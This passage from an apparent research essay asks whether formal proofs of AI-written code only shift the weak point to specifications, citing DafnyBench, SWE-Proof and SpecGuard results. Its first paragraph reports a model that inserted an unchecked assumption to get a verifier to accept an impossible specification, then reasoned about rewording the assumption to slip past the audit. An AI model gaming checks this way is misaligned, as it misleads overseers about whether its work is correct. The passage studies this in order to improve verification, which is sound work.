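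Those rates were measured after training that punished tampering, and the search for assumed proofs covers only known tricks. In one logged episode, the model worked out that the specification was impossible to satisfy and inserted an unchecked assumption, and the verifier accepted every obligation. After the audit penalised this, the model reasoned about whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

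The audit also cannot detect a specification that was weak from the start. Tan's filter rejected 149 of the 443 DafnyBench tasks it rated, for various reasons, so some of the programs in the 93.5 per cent may satisfy a specification that is too weak.

### Does proof only move the weak point?

These results give some support to the view that proof gains little because it moves the weak point from the tests to the specification. Tan comes close to this view when he writes that training on verifier results "moves reward design into the formal artifact". A weak specification can even be worse than a thin testbench. The circuit that always outputs 255 satisfies its assertion for every pair of operands but fails the test 3 + 4 = 7. Adding a few ordinary tests to any proof takes little effort and can catch such errors.

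But proving designs against a specification does change what a search can exploit. Even with strict tests, the earlier search of 3,200 attempts was almost certain to produce a wrong design that passed. If each design must instead be proved to meet the adder's two-line specification, and the solver and its set-up are sound, no design that violates the specification can pass, however many candidates the system tries. Any remaining gap is in the specification, which a reader can check before the search begins. For example, a reader would immediately suspect a requirement that the result be at least 0.

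The case for proof then depends on whether people can review specifications properly. Defenders of proof can point out that a specification is often much shorter than a program. The adder's two-line specification stays the same whether the circuit is small and slow or large and fast. People also don't have to review the proof, which Tan reports is often three to ten times as long as the code in published projects.

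A specification's length advantage shrinks in realistic software. The median specification has 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof. In the SWE-Proof tasks where the model only had to complete the proof, the specification averaged 122 of the 158 lines the model saw, so a reviewer who read only the specification would still read most of the text. Claude wrote its assertions for the four OpenTitan blocks from documentation that ran from 424 to 2,076 lines and contradicted the circuits, even though the project is mature. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty. Tan cites a project in which expert mathematicians spent a month translating the statement of one theorem into Lean.

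Models can do the translation faster, and *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) measures how well they do it. The system looks for tasks whose tests contradict the request, like the altered adder test that expects 254. One agent writes a Lean specification from the request and the code without seeing the tests, and another translates the tests into Lean. The system then tries to prove that every program that follows the specification must fail a test, and Lean checks the proof. GPT-5.6 Sol produced such proofs for 51.1 per cent of SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests.

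A manual audit of 60 proofs found that the formal statements matched the task in 52. The other eight were valid proofs of statements that did not match the task. People found these mismatches, which is evidence that review works. Review is needed because the error rate was about one in eight and the Lean kernel cannot detect this kind of mistake.

Even a faithful specification may describe only a model of the program. On SWE-Proof, Ma, Zhang and colleagues also asked their agent for both a verified Nagini program with the required behaviour and a patch to the real repository. Before training, the Nagini program verified in 76.1 per cent of held-out episodes, but the patch passed the project's own tests in only 59.6 per cent, so in at least 16 per cent of episodes the proof succeeded and the patch failed the tests. Training raised the best figures to 88.1 and 72.5 per cent, which left a similar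 gap. Some of those tests may reject correct patches, as audits found with SWE-bench Verified, but the proof could not show whether the patch was correct, because it did not cover the patch.

Review is most likely to help where a result is easy to state but hard to compute. For example, the specification of a multiplier is one line, `y == a * b`, however complex the circuit. But multipliers are also hard for solvers to verify.
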